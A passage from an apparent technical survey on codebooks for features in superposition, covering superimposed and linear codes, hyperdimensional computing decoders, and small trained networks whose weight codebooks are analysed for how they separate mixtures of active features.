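The guarantees so far require a fixed limit on the number of active features, and most don't allow for damaged codewords. De Marco and Kowalski construct codebooks without a fixed limit. When k codewords are active, a readout needs only the first positions of each codeword, and the number of positions grows as k² log M / α^(2+ε), where ε can be any small positive constant. The readout therefore needs to check more positions only when more features are active. Within these positions, more than a fraction 1 − α of each active codeword's 1s are in places where no other active codeword has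 a 1, so the codeword can still be recognised if some of them are lost.

The codewords are random. The bit at position r is 1 with probability 1/√(r/ln M + 1), so 1s become rarer towards the end. An algorithm then checks every pair of codewords and draws a new codebook if any pair shares too many 1s. For large M, the first draw usually passes. This check answers Kautz and Singleton's objection that a particular random code might be bad. The guarantee also holds if each codeword is shifted by a different amount, which helps radio devices that start sending at different times. Tolerating shifts has no obvious use in a layer where every neuron has a fixed place.

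### Keeping real sums a fixed distance apart

Two distinct real sums of codewords can still be too close to tell apart in noisy activations. *Superimposed Codes in R^n* (Ericson and Györfi, 1988) therefore uses codewords of length 1 and requires the sums of any two different sets of up to m codewords to be at least d apart. The empty set counts too, and its sum is zero, so d can't be larger than 1. If noise moves the activation vector by less than d/2, the nearest sum is always the correct one.

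A codebook of M codewords in n dimensions has rate (log M)/n. Packing spheres gives an upper limit on this rate. Every sum of m codewords lies within distance m of the origin, and if the sums are at least d apart, spheres of radius d/2 around them can't overlap. A ball of radius m + d/2 has room for at most (1 + 2m/d)ⁿ of these spheres. Since there are at least (M/m)ᵐ sets of m codewords, the rate can't exceed about (log m)/m when m is large and n is much larger.

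For the lower limit, Ericson and Györfi set each codeword entry to 1/√n or −1/√n at random, with equal probability. If two disjoint sets of codewords have an odd number of members in total, every entry of the difference between their sums is at least 1/√n in size, so the sums are at least 1 apart. If the total is an even number 2j, the sums are close only if nearly every entry of the difference is zero or small. The probability that a given entry is zero or small is roughly 1/√j.

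The probability that two such sums nearly coincide therefore falls roughly as j^(−n/2), while the number of pairs of sets grows as M²ʲ. For large m, the largest sets limit the rate most, and a random codebook almost certainly works if its rate is below (log m)/4m.

Füredi and Ruszinkó later lowered the upper limit on the rate to (log m)/2m. As Danev, Füredi and Ruszinkó explain in *Multiple Access Euclidean Channel*, most sums are much closer together than the first argument assumes. If m codewords are drawn at random, the average squared distance of their sum from its mean is at most m. At least half of all sums therefore lie in a ball of radius 2√m. Packing spheres into this smaller ball halves the limit.

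For large m, the best possible codebook can therefore hold at most about the square of the number of features that a random one can. For the same number of features, it needs about half as many dimensions. The required distance d doesn't affect the leading term of either limit. *Sparsity in Information Theory and Biology* (Milenkovic, 2008) reports the same two limits for features whose strengths can be any nonzero whole number from −t to t, as long as t stays constant.

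### Random and linear codebooks with different readouts

For 2²⁰ features and mixtures of up to 16, the proofs show that about 320 dimensions are enough for a random codebook to keep all sums at least 1 apart with 99% probability. The argument with the smaller ball shows that no codebook can keep them that far apart with fewer than 68 dimensions.

A random linear codebook needs far more dimensions. With fewer than about 1,800, some mixtures of 16 features are likely to have exactly equal sums, because of the same XOR-closed sets of labels that led to coincidences in 1,000 dimensions.

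Random codewords are better for a readout that compares whole mixtures, but linear ones have the better guarantee when each feature has its own inner-product readout with a threshold. By the earlier bounds, a random codebook needs about 62,000 dimensions for such separate readouts to read every mixture of 16 features correctly, and a random linear codebook needs about 37,000.

Comparing whole mixtures one by one is impossible, because there are about 10⁸³ sets of 16 features. Milenkovic lists faster algorithms. Linear programming takes on the order of M³ steps, or about 10¹⁸ in this example. Subspace pursuit, which repeatedly improves a guess at the set of active features, takes about nMm steps, or 5 × 10⁹. Both need a stronger guarantee than distinct sums, namely that every weighted sum of up to 3m codewords has nearly the length it would have if the codewords were perpendicular.

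Linear structure can speed up one part of the search. If the codewords come from a low-density parity-check code, in which each parity check involves few positions, a standard decoder can look for the codeword closest to the activation vector without computing every inner product. According to Milenkovic, the computation required is proportional to n or n³, depending on the decoder.

These savings depend on few features being active. Erdoğan, Maringer and Polyanskii (2022), in *Signature Codes for a Noisy Adder Multiple Access Channel*, study codes that let a receiver recover any set of active codewords, however large, from its integer sum, even if a limited fraction of the sum's entries are wrong. For M features, their best codes need a number of dimensions proportional to M/log M, so the number of features can exceed the number of dimensions only by a factor that grows as log M.

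### Algebraic codebooks for real sums

Designed codebooks are most useful when there are few dimensions and few active features. In *A construction of superimposed codes for the Euclidean channel*, Anderson (1994) compared one such design with the known limits for large codes. Danev and colleagues describe several others, including one by Ericson and Györfi that starts from a binary linear code containing the all-ones word.

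In such a code, every codeword has an inverted partner, and their ±1 forms cancel when both are active. Ericson and Györfi therefore keep only the codewords that start with 0, and delete that bit. The shortened codewords are still closed under XOR, so they form a linear codebook. Their real sums stay apart if the original code has a large enough minimum distance.

This construction turns the extended Hamming code, which has 8 bits and four basis words, into the simplex code together with its all-zero word. If its codewords have length 1, the sums for any two of the 128 sets of the features A to G are at least 1 apart.

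A larger example starts from a linear code with 32 bits and 11 basis words, in which every codeword other than all zeros and all ones has 12, 16 or 20 ones. The construction leaves 1,024 codewords in 31 dimensions, with overlaps of 7/31, −1/31 or −9/31. Two sums of two features each, with no feature in common, then have a squared distance of at least

4 − 4 · 9/31 − 8 · 7/31 = 32/31.

The other combinations of up to two features are also at least 1 apart. In a random codebook of this size, even among single features, about 870 pairs would be less than 1 apart. Ordinary inner-product readouts also work, because when at most two features are active, each active feature scores at least 22/31 and each inactive one scores at most 14/31.

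Under XOR, or after a layer with one ReLU per entry, this codebook has the same kinds of ambiguity as any complete linear code. So its real sums are useful only if a readout takes them before the ReLU or the layer uses pairs of neurons with opposite signs.

Danev and colleagues also show that if all overlaps in a codebook lie between −1/(2m) and 1/(2m), the sums of any two different sets of up to m codewords are at least 1 apart. If two sets share no codewords and contain r in total, the squared distance between their sums is at least r − r(r−1)/(2m), which is at least 1 for r from 1 to 2m.

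Another of their conditions allows larger negative overlaps if the positive ones are small enough. It applies to a known family of codebooks with (q+1)(q³+1) features in q(q²−q+1) dimensions, for any prime power q ≥ 3, and guarantees the same distance with up to q − 1 features active. For example, the codebook for q = 4 has 325 features in 52 dimensions, and up to three can be active. But the Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be, so a large codebook that relies on either condition needs at least about m² dimensions. For large m, a random codebook can keep its sums apart with far fewer dimensions.

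Another design from the same chapter avoids the quadratic growth but guarantees less distance between sums. It uses a set of whole numbers chosen so that sums of up to m of them are all different. Finite-field algebra can produce such a set. The binary digits of each number, scaled down, form a codeword. The sum of the codewords determines the sum of the numbers, so different mixtures have different sums. For slightly more than 2²⁰ features and m = 16, this takes 321 dimensions, about as many as a random codebook, but the guaranteed distance is only 0.06 instead of 1. A readout that recovers the sum of the numbers directly would also need weights as large as 2³²⁰, which would magnify even tiny errors.

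### Comparison of the constructions

The table lists the codebooks by type of sum. The figures for random codebooks assume a 1% chance that the draw fails. "One readout per feature" means one inner product or count, followed by a threshold.

| Codebook | Features | Dimensions | Sum | Active features allowed | Decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCH columns | 1,048,575 | 40 | XOR | 2 | One quadratic equation in a finite field |
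| BCH columns with doubled bits | 1,048,575 | 80 | OR | 2 | Recover the XOR, then solve the same equation |
| Polynomials of degree below 2, plus whole blocks | 56 | 49 | OR or real | 6 | One readout per feature |
| Polynomials of degree below 3 | 343 | 49 | OR or real | 3 | One readout per feature |
| Linear code with 10 basis words | 1,024 | 31 | Real | 2 | One readout per feature |
| Random ±1 codewords, comparing whole mixtures | 1,048,576 | 320 | Real | 16 | Search through about 10⁸³ sets, unless a faster algorithm's conditions hold |
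| Random ±1 codewords, with thresholds | 1,048,576 | 62,000 | Real | 16 | One readout per feature |
| Random linear codewords, with thresholds | 1,048,576 | 37,000 | Real | 16 | One readout per feature |

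## Experiments with linear codebooks in hyperdimensional computing

Closure under XOR can be an advantage in hyperdimensional computing, because some combinations of codewords are supposed to produce new valid codewords. Raviv proposed linear codes for this purpose and tested them in software.

*Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) uses the name bundling for the real addition that collects items into a set, and binding for the entrywise product of ±1 vectors, or XOR, that ties items together. A scene with a green circle and a blue triangle becomes

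green·circle + blue·triangle.

Adding the four attribute vectors without binding them would lose the information about which colour belongs to which shape, as in Thorpe's compositional code.

Binding is its own inverse, since the square of every entry is 1. To find the shape of the green object, we multiply the scene by green, which gives circle + green·blue·triangle. We then look for the shape with the highest inner product with this result. For this to work, the second term must have a low overlap with every shape. With random codebooks, this requires a separate guarantee about products of codewords. If colours and shapes come from one linear code, the product is also a codeword, so a single bound on the overlaps between codewords is enough.

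Binding creates relations between objects even when the attribute vectors in the codebooks are drawn independently at random. For example, the product of the vectors for a red circle, a blue circle and a red square is the vector for a blue square, because red and circle each occur twice and cancel. If those three vectors are added, an inner-product readout of the sum gives the absent blue square a score near zero. But if neurons cube the sum, the blue square appears as a spurious feature, as in a linear codebook.

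### Splitting one code into subcodes

Raviv gives each attribute its own subcode, a subset of the linear code that is itself closed under XOR. In the simplex code, 0000000, A, B and C could represent four colours, and 0000000 and D two shapes. The eight colour-shape combinations use all eight codewords. For example, colour A with shape D gives E, and colour C with shape D gives G.

The answer is ambiguous if the two subcodes share a nonzero word. Suppose the shapes are 0000000, A, D and E, so A belongs to both subcodes. Then G could mean colour C with shape D or colour B with shape E. In general, if k ⊕ v = k′ ⊕ v′, then k ⊕ k′ = v ⊕ v′, and this word is in both subcodes. Every combination therefore has as many interpretations as the subcodes have words in common.

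With three or more attributes, the answer is unique only if no nonempty selection of basis words from all the subcodes together XORs to zero. Checking that each pair of subcodes shares only the zero word isn't enough. The subcodes {0000000, A}, {0000000, B} and {0000000, C} pass that check, but two different sets of attributes give the same vector because A ⊕ B = C. When the vectors are long, randomly drawn basis words almost always meet the full requirement.

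### Taking a bound vector apart

Finding the attributes of one object means solving linear equations modulo 2. In the simplex example, the basis words are A = 0001111 and B = 0110011 for colour and D = 1010101 for shape, and the object's vector is 1101001. The vector has a 1 at position 1, where only D has a 1, so the object must contain D. Positions 2 and 4 show in the same way that it contains B and A. The object's colour is therefore A ⊕ B = C, and its shape is D.

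The number of steps needed to solve the equations doesn't depend on overlaps. It grows at most with the cube of the total number of basis words and in proportion to the vector length. Five attributes with 128 values each have about 34 billion combinations, but the equations have only 35 unknowns.

Raviv tested three to five attributes, with three, five or seven basis words each, in 500, 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions. The method succeeded in all ten runs of every setting and took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

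The baseline was a resonator network, which *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) introduced. The network keeps an estimate for each attribute. To update one, it multiplies the object's vector by the other estimates, which should leave a noisy version of that attribute's codeword. It then compares the result with every codeword for the attribute, adds up the codewords weighted by similarity, and takes the sign of each entry. In 500 dimensions, the network succeeded in 40% of runs with three attributes of eight values each and in 10% with four such attributes. It failed in every other 500-dimensional setting.

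These rates are surprisingly low, since three attributes of eight values have only 512 combinations. In *On the Role of Noise in Factorizers for Disentangling Distributed Representations*, Karunaratne, Hersche and colleagues (2024) found that basic resonator networks with random codebooks and 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions can handle about 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁷ combinations for two, three and four attributes with at least 99% accuracy. Raviv also counted a run as a failure if listing the codewords alone took ten times as long as the whole algebraic method, but the linear subcodes are probably the main reason the rates are low.

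This happens because of the step that adds up weighted codewords, which is Hebb's rule again. For a complete linear subcode, the step only adds up entries within groups of positions, where two positions are in the same group if each basis word has the same bit at both. Three basis words give eight groups. Any ±1 vector that is constant within each group passes through unchanged, and there are 256 such vectors, of which only eight are codewords. With seven basis words, there can be 2¹²⁸ such vectors but still only 128 codewords, so the step hardly moves an estimate towards a codeword.

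A resonator network's usual starting point is also poor for linear subcodes. It is the sum of all codewords for each attribute, which for a linear subcode is zero except where every basis word has a 0. The first update can use only positions where the sums for all the other attributes are nonzero. In 500 dimensions, there are about eight such positions for three attributes of eight values, about one for four attributes of eight values, and fewer than one on average in all other settings. The success rates fall in the same order.

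Raviv's test therefore shows that algebra works very well on linear codebooks and that resonator networks work poorly on them. It doesn't compare linear codebooks with the random codebooks that resonator networks were designed for.

Methods for random codebooks have also improved. A resonator network can get stuck in a repeating cycle of estimates, and Karunaratne and colleagues found that adding noise increases the number of combinations it can handle at least 50-fold. Yeung, Zakeri and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition*, replaced the resonator's update with a process used in image generators and doubled its capacity. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FactorHD*, cite a case with 256 dimensions and three attributes, each with 256 possible values. Resonator networks fail on it, while a noisy version reaches 99.71% accuracy after an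 average of 3,312 iterations. With linear subcodes and no errors in the vector, a problem of that size has 24 unknowns.

### Finding the members of a bundle

Bundles are harder to decompose because they are sums over the real numbers. Raviv's algorithm uses the entries of the sum to rule out most codewords before computing any scores. It needs the parity-check matrix and the number of codewords in the bundle.

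Suppose a bundle contains A, B and D from the simplex code. Their sum is (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −3). The last entry is −3, so all three members have −1 there. The first two entries are 1, so exactly one member has −1 at each of those positions. At most two members are involved, so at least one has +1 at both. The algorithm therefore searches for a codeword whose bits start with 00 and end with 1. Solving the parity checks with these bits fixed leaves only A.

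The score of A is 5, as it should be for one of three members, so the algorithm subtracts A, leaving (0, 0, −2, 2, 0, 0, −2). Both remaining members must have the bits 1, 0 and 1 at positions 3, 4 and 7, and one of them must have a 0 at position 1. B is the only codeword that meets both conditions, and subtracting it leaves D.

The same counting argument works for a bundle of s members. If each of m positions is −1 in exactly i members, and im < s, then at least one member has +1 at all m positions.

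Closure limits what the algorithm can learn from positions where all members agree. If three members agree at a position, their XOR has the same entry there, so that position can never exclude the XOR. In the example, G is the XOR of A, B and D and also has −1 at position 7, but fixing positions 1 and 2 excludes it. In larger codes such a word can remain among the candidates, and the algorithm then has to reject it by its score.

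Raviv compared this algorithm with an exhaustive search that computes the score of every codeword. The table shows some of the results, with average times per bundle.

| Dimensions | Codewords | Members | Raviv's algorithm | Exhaustive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1,024 | 3 | 100 of 100, 0.095 s | 100 of 100, 2.08 s |
| 200 | 1,024 | 5 | 100 of 100, 0.32 s | 81 of 100, 2.08 s |
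| 500 | 4,096 | 5 | 100 of 100, 1.34 s | 100 of 100, 20.3 s |
| 500 | 16,384 | 9 | 98 of 100, 75.4 s | 83 of 100, 80 s |
| 1,000 | 16,384 | 9 | 10 of 10, 145 s | 10 of 10, 159 s |
| 1,000 | 262,144 | 9 | 10 of 10, 273 s | 10 of 10, 2,570 s |
| 1,000 | 262,144 | 11 | 10 of 10, 501 s | 10 of 10, 2,526 s |

A run counted as a success only if the program returned exactly the codewords in the bundle. The exhaustive search failed more often when the bundle was large for the number of dimensions. Raviv suspects that searching a smaller set helps because the set contains fewer wrong codewords with high scores. The experiment had no random codebook for comparison, so we can't tell whether closure contributed to the failures. It also involved no trained network, and a program with the parity-check matrix and the number of codewords in the bundle has information that a later layer may lack. The results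 are therefore weak evidence about whether a trained network would mistake two active features for a third.

The speed-up ranges from about 20-fold to none, and it shrinks as bundles grow because fewer positions have a sum that fixes anything. Nine members in 1,000 dimensions all agree at only about four positions, and the counting argument fixes eight more. This rough estimate leaves about 64 candidates out of 262,144 codewords. The actual speed-up was only about ninefold, presumably because solving the equations takes most of the time.

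The exhaustive search was also unusually slow, at about 10 milliseconds per codeword. A linear codebook allows a much faster version, which a random codebook does not. The score of a codeword depends on a position only through the bits that the basis words have there. We can therefore add up the bundle's entries for each possible pattern of these bits, then apply a fast Walsh–Hadamard transform to the totals. This gives the exact scores of all 2ᵏ codewords with k·2ᵏ additions. For 262,144 codewords, that is 4.7 million additions, compared with 262 million multiplications for separate inner products in 1,000 dimensions.

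Raviv's last experiment comes closer to a comparison with random codebooks. It measures how many bound pairs a program can recover from one bundle, using 256 dimensions and two attributes with up to 128 values each. Over 1,000 runs, the linear method succeeded every time with four pairs, 99.9% of the time with five and 97.1% of the time with six. In earlier work that Raviv cites, resonator networks exceeded 99% only with a single pair, while sequential decoding reached that level with up to five pairs and a method that tries several decodings in parallel reached it with up to eight.

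The linear codebook's limit probably has little to do with closure. By a normal approximation, choosing the five highest of all 16,384 scores would succeed about 99.6% of the time with either kind of codebook, and choosing the six highest would succeed about 93% of the time. Decoding eight pairs requires a method that considers the members jointly, and Raviv suggests trying this with linear codes too.

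### Noise and larger errors

All these linear methods assume an exact vector. A single wrong sign in a bound vector usually leaves the equations without a solution. Bundles tolerate small errors, because the possible values of each entry are 2 apart and rounding removes any error below 1. But this works only if every member has strength 1, and feature strengths in a neural network usually vary.

Raviv expects errors in practice, since one intended use is to train a network to describe an image as a bundle of bound vectors. An extra decoding step would first have to correct the wrong signs. Correcting errors in random linear codes is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every large code. Deng and Raviv (2025) write in *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* that this difficulty severely limits the original design.

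The hardness matters less for small codes like those in the bundle experiments. With 18 basis words, the fast transform can score every codeword even if the input is noisy, and a small amount of noise changes the scores only slightly. With 35 basis words, the transform would need a table of 34 billion entries.

For larger codes, Deng and Raviv start from Reed–Solomon codewords, as Kautz and Singleton did, but replace each symbol with a Walsh vector instead of a one-hot block. Walsh vectors preserve addition, so the code remains closed under XOR and binding works as before. The field has N elements, each codeword consists of N blocks of N entries, and the Reed–Solomon polynomials have degree below K.

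With N = 32 and K = 4, this gives 2²⁰ codewords in 1,024 dimensions. Two codewords agree in at most three of the 32 blocks and are perpendicular in the rest, so their overlap lies between 0 and 3/32. In a sum of ten codewords, each member's normalised score is at least 1 and every other codeword's is at most 0.94. Separate readouts can therefore find any ten active features, though with little room for noise. The earlier guarantee for a random linear codebook of about this size covers only three active features.

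Deng and Raviv's decoder is more robust but can handle fewer members. It computes 32 inner products per block and rounds them to whole numbers. Because different Walsh vectors are perpendicular, these numbers are the counts of members with each symbol in that block. An algorithm for Reed–Solomon codes then finds polynomials that match the counts. The counts in a block are correct if the noise in it is less than half as long as a single codeword's part of that block, and the algorithm can tolerate a limited number of wrong blocks.

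Deng and Raviv note that random linear codes have more codewords for a given maximum overlap, which is true of very large codebooks but not of this one. A random linear codebook with 2²⁰ codewords in 1,024 dimensions typically has a maximum overlap of about 0.15, compared with 0.094 here. With 2⁵⁰ codewords, also in 1,024 dimensions, the random code is slightly better, at about 0.25 compared with 0.28.

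The decoder can handle up to (N−1)/(K−1) different members, rounded down, and Deng and Raviv give an example where no decoder could handle more. It uses polynomials of degree below 2 over the field with seven elements, so the limit is six members. One bundle contains the seven constant polynomials 0 through 6, and the other contains x through x + 6. At every position, each bundle has each of the seven symbols exactly once, so their real sums are identical. The first bundle is closed under addition, and the second is a shifted copy of it. Large random linear codebooks have coincidences of the same kind.

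## Experiments with small networks whose codebooks can be read

A neural network learns its codebook during training, whereas the designer of a hyperdimensional system chooses one. In a small network with one layer of neurons, researchers can read the codebook from the weights, because a feature's codeword is the list of its input weights to the neurons. Most of the networks below relate to a theory that assumes sparse random codewords, in which each feature uses only a few neurons.

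### Sparse random codewords and error correction

Hänni and colleagues study how to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, the task that Newgas later used for training. One of their constructions uses codewords of 0s and 1s. With m inputs and d neurons, each input has weight 1 to a given neuron with probability log² m/√d, and weight 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are on.

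A readout for "A and B" averages the roughly log⁴ m neurons that receive both inputs. All of these neurons respond when both inputs are on. When A is on and B is off, one responds only if it also receives another active input, which is rare because the codewords are sparse. The error shrinks as 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed number of active inputs.

Each layer of a deep network passes its errors to the next, and Hänni and colleagues warn that these errors could grow exponentially with depth. They therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer that computes. This layer gives every feature a new codeword. Each entry of the codeword is nonzero with probability 1/√(ds), where s is the largest number of active features, and nonzero entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer reads the strength of every feature, adds up the new codewords in proportion, and rounds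 each entry of the sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounding removes any error smaller than 1/3 and can be done with a few ReLUs per entry.

Suppose 10,000 neurons hold 20,000 features, of which four are active. A new codeword then has about 50 nonzero entries, and each neuron belongs to about 100 codewords. If every readout is off by about 0.01 in a random direction, the errors at a neuron add up to about 0.1, and rounding removes them.

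The correction fails if the errors at a neuron exceed 1/3, which limits the number of features to roughly d^1.5. It also fails where three or more active codewords push a neuron's sum above 2 or below −2, but sparse codewords rarely overlap this much. The layer removes small errors but leaves the sum of two codewords, a mixture of two real features, unchanged. Hänni and colleagues expect that a network with such layers would barely react to small changes in its activations.

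### A network that computes 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons

Sparse codewords also appear in a network trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier network, which had seemed to succeed at this task, mixed its inputs through a connection that bypasses the neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed that connection. In their data, each input is zero with probability 98% and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1.

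The result depends on how training measures errors. With the usual squared error, the network computes half of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computes all 100 about equally well, and its loss is about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, produced an even solution like this. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power, so the fourth power penalizes ignoring a feature much more heavily.

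The trained codewords are easy to read because the input weights fall into two groups. A feature has weights of about 0.34 to its own five to seven neurons and about −0.02 to all the others. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When one feature is active, the ReLU sets the slightly negative values to zero, so only the feature's own neurons stay on.

Apart from scale, the output weights nearly match the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them (cosine similarity 0.996). Since the codewords have few neurons in common, this readout is close to an ordinary inner-product readout. The network also shrinks its outputs to about 81% of the correct value, which reduces the false signal that an active feature causes at the outputs of inactive ones.

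Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature by moving the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another feature with an equally long codeword. The second feature's output was the strongest in every case. The test uses one codeword at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when two codewords are added.

This codebook can't be a complete linear code. In a linear code, exactly half of the codewords have a 1 at any position that the code uses, so with 50 neurons the average codeword would use 25 of them instead of five or six.

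### Even loads and few shared neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether the particular codewords matter by replacing them with designed ones and fitting only three numbers: the weight to a feature's own neurons, the weight to the other neurons, and the scale of the output. In a biregular code, every codeword contains the same number of neurons and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The designed codes in the table use five neurons per feature.

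| Codewords | Loss relative to the trained network |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 1.90 |
| Biregular | 1.67 |
| Random, with fewer shared neurons | 1.36 |
| Biregular, with fewer shared neurons | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own, with three fitted numbers | 1.13 |

To reduce sharing, a program repeatedly picked two features and tried swapping a neuron from one with a neuron from the other. It squared the number of neurons shared by each pair of features, and kept the swap if the sum of these squares over all pairs did not increase. Reducing sharing helped more than evening out the loads, and doing both gave the best result.

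Balancing the neurons' loads and exchanging neurons between codewords work well together because balancing reduces the total amount of sharing and exchanges spread it more evenly. A neuron that belongs to r codewords is shared by r(r−1)/2 pairs of features. If all 50 neurons belong to ten codewords each, this adds up to 2,250 cases of sharing. Random codewords have about 2,475 because their loads are uneven. Exchanges can't change the total, since each neuron keeps the same number of codewords. In a random code, about 355 of the 4,950 pairs of features have two or more neurons in common, and these pairs are especially harmful because the error is raised to the fourth power.

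The same kind of count suggests why five neurons per feature work well. If no two features share more than one neuron, each pair of neurons can belong to only one codeword. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. One hundred codewords of five neurons contain 1,000 pairs, which is within this limit, but one hundred codewords of six would contain 1,500. The trained network averages about 5.5 neurons per feature, which is close to the limit.

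A codebook with at most one shared neuron does exist. Number the neurons from 0 to 49 in a ring, and for every starting point t take the two codewords

{t, t+5, t+6, t+8, t+22} and {t, t+4, t+11, t+23, t+41},

counting modulo 50. All distances between two neurons of the same codeword are different, both within each pattern and between the two patterns, so no pair of neurons occurs in two codewords. The codebook is also cover-free for four active features, because four codewords contain at most four of the five neurons of another. With random codewords of five neurons, a readout that checks whether all of a feature's neurons are on would report about 0.32 spurious features per mixture of four.

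The losses in the table, however, combine errors at active and inactive outputs, so a code could have a low loss and still produce an occasional spurious feature. Only about a quarter of the inputs contain two or more positive features, so mixtures have limited weight in the average loss. All the designed codes were also sparse, and none was linear.

### How many active features a trained codebook can separate

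Borobia and colleagues came closer to measuring how well a codebook handles mixtures. They trained networks with 50 to 400 neurons, most of them with twice as many features as neurons, and compared their codebooks with untrained random ones. For each feature, they calculated the largest number of features that can be active at once while some weighted sum with a threshold can still distinguish all mixtures that contain the feature from all that don't.

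With 50 neurons, the worst feature's limit averaged 4.49 in networks trained on the fourth power of the error and 3.16 in random codebooks. The limit has to exceed the number of active features, so these trained codebooks could handle any mixture of up to four features, and random ones any mixture of up to three. The ring codebook above can also handle any mixture of up to four, because an active feature scores at least 5 and an inactive one at most 4. In networks trained on squared error, some features could no longer be separated once two were active.

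The improvement comes from training the codewords. When Borobia and colleagues kept a random codebook fixed and trained only the output weights, the limit with 50 neurons was 2.88, no better than without training. Training the codewords as well raised it to 4.47. The relative advantage of trained codewords shrinks in wider networks, from 42% with 50 neurons to 18% with 400, where the limit is 10.5 with trained codewords and 8.9 with random ones.

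The calculation applies to the sum of codewords before the ReLU, where linear codebooks work about as well as random ones. So even this measure would not detect the ambiguity that a linear codebook has after the ReLU.

### Why training settles on irregular codewords

Vaintrob, who worked with Hänni on the theory, trained a small network on error correction alone and described it informally in January 2026. Two or three of its input features are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little noise added to each. The network has to return the input without the noise, but its hidden layer has fewer neurons than features. The neurons compute tanh³, which stays near zero for small inputs and levels off for large ones. The loss gives extra weight to active features, since a network could otherwise get a low loss by always returning zero.

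When a network has more neurons than features, its trained weights take only a few distinct values and form a regular pattern. With 1,024 neurons and 3,072 features, the input weights still cluster near 0 and at magnitudes of about 1.5, but the values within each cluster are scattered and the large weights appear to be randomly placed.

Vaintrob explains this by frustration, a term from physics for conditions that can't all be met at once. For example, three magnets may each be pushed to point opposite to the other two, but they can't all do so. Similarly, features would interfere least if all their codewords were perpendicular, but there are too many codewords for that. Many irregular arrangements are then about equally good, and Vaintrob's simplified theory predicts that almost any random pattern with the right share of nonzero weights is close to optimal.

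In a more exact version of this theory, all the nonzero input weights of a neuron have the same sign. Because tanh³ is an odd function, reversing the signs of all of a neuron's input and output weights doesn't change the network's output. The codewords are therefore effectively sparse strings of 0s and 1s, much like those in the 100-ReLU network.

If training picks roughly at random among many equally good patterns, it will almost never pick a linear code. Ten basis words of 1,024 bits each, or 10,240 bits in total, specify a linear codebook of 1,023 features. An arbitrary codebook of the same size takes more than a million bits to specify, so linear codebooks are a tiny fraction of all possible codebooks.

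This argument is weaker when there are only slightly more features than neurons. In a variant with 768 features, 512 neurons and a different activation function, Vaintrob saw some regular structure that the theory doesn't explain. Even in the larger network, two of the clusters seem to have more structure than the theory predicts. The features in these experiments were also interchangeable. If some features depend on others, training may favor some patterns, and counting the possible codebooks then does little to predict the result.

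### How a small network responds to mixtures

In their June 2026 paper on error correction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used Vaintrob's architecture to check a test they had designed for language models. They drew sparse random codewords with entries 0, +1 and −1 instead of training the weights, and fitted only two numbers, the input and output scales. The network had 1,024 neurons and four, eight or sixteen times as many features, with about 154, 102 and 77 nonzero entries per codeword respectively.

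The test starts from an input with two active features and pushes it along the directions of two others. Because of the error correction, a small push has little effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded how large the push had to be before the output changed by half of the most that a single feature could change it. In an example with 8,192 features, the results were:

| Direction of the push | Size needed |
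| --- | --- |
| One feature | about 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Two features in equal parts | 4.70 |
| Random direction | 5.93 |

The network therefore responds to a single feature sooner than to an equal mixture of two, and to both sooner than to a random direction. An exponent p summarises the difference. Let r₁ and r₂ be the pushes needed along each feature alone. Pushes of x₁ and x₂ at the same time are then just large enough when

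(x₁/r₁)ᵖ + (x₂/r₂)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the total length of the push matters, relative to r₁ and r₂. A larger p means a mixture needs a longer push than a single feature. The fitted values of the exponent p for true features were between 3 and 3.4, and highest with the most features per neuron. They fell towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the pushes from true features towards random directions.

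A rough calculation gives almost the same exponent. It assumes that the two codewords share no neurons, and it ignores the features that were already active. A single feature reaches half its maximum effect when tanh³ is 0.5 at each of its neurons, which requires an input of 1.08. An equal mixture reaches twice as many neurons, but the input to each is smaller by a factor of √2. For the same total effect, tanh³ has to be 0.35 at each neuron, which requires an input of 0.88. The total push is therefore √2 × 0.88 = 1.25, or 15% more than for one feature, which corresponds to an exponent of 3.4.

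Dense codewords would reverse the result. If every entry is +1 or −1, two codewords cancel at half the neurons and reinforce at the other half, where the input is √2 times as large as for a single feature. By the same calculation, the mixture needs a push about 7% smaller than a single feature needs, and the exponent falls to about 1.7. This holds for both random and random linear codebooks, because any two codewords are related in the same way in both.

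The exponent in this network therefore depends on how few neurons each feature uses, and is not evidence for or against closure. Detecting closure would require pushing along A and B and checking the output for a third feature C whose codeword is the XOR of A's and B's codewords.

### Shared codewords and unions

Some designs deliberately give multiple features the same codeword. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) introduced a method that Adler and colleagues call feature channel coding. Their example is a layer that computes "x₃ and x₆", "x₂ and x₄" and "x₇ and x₉". Inputs 3 and 6 connect to exactly the same neurons, which compute the AND of the two.

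If a codeword uses w of n neurons, two independent random codewords share only about w²/n neurons. The construction by Hänni and colleagues has to read each AND from these few shared neurons, whereas channel coding uses all w neurons. But channel coding computes ANDs only for the pairs the designer chose, and the layer can't distinguish x₃ from x₆. If strengths can vary, it also can't distinguish x₃ at double strength from both inputs together.

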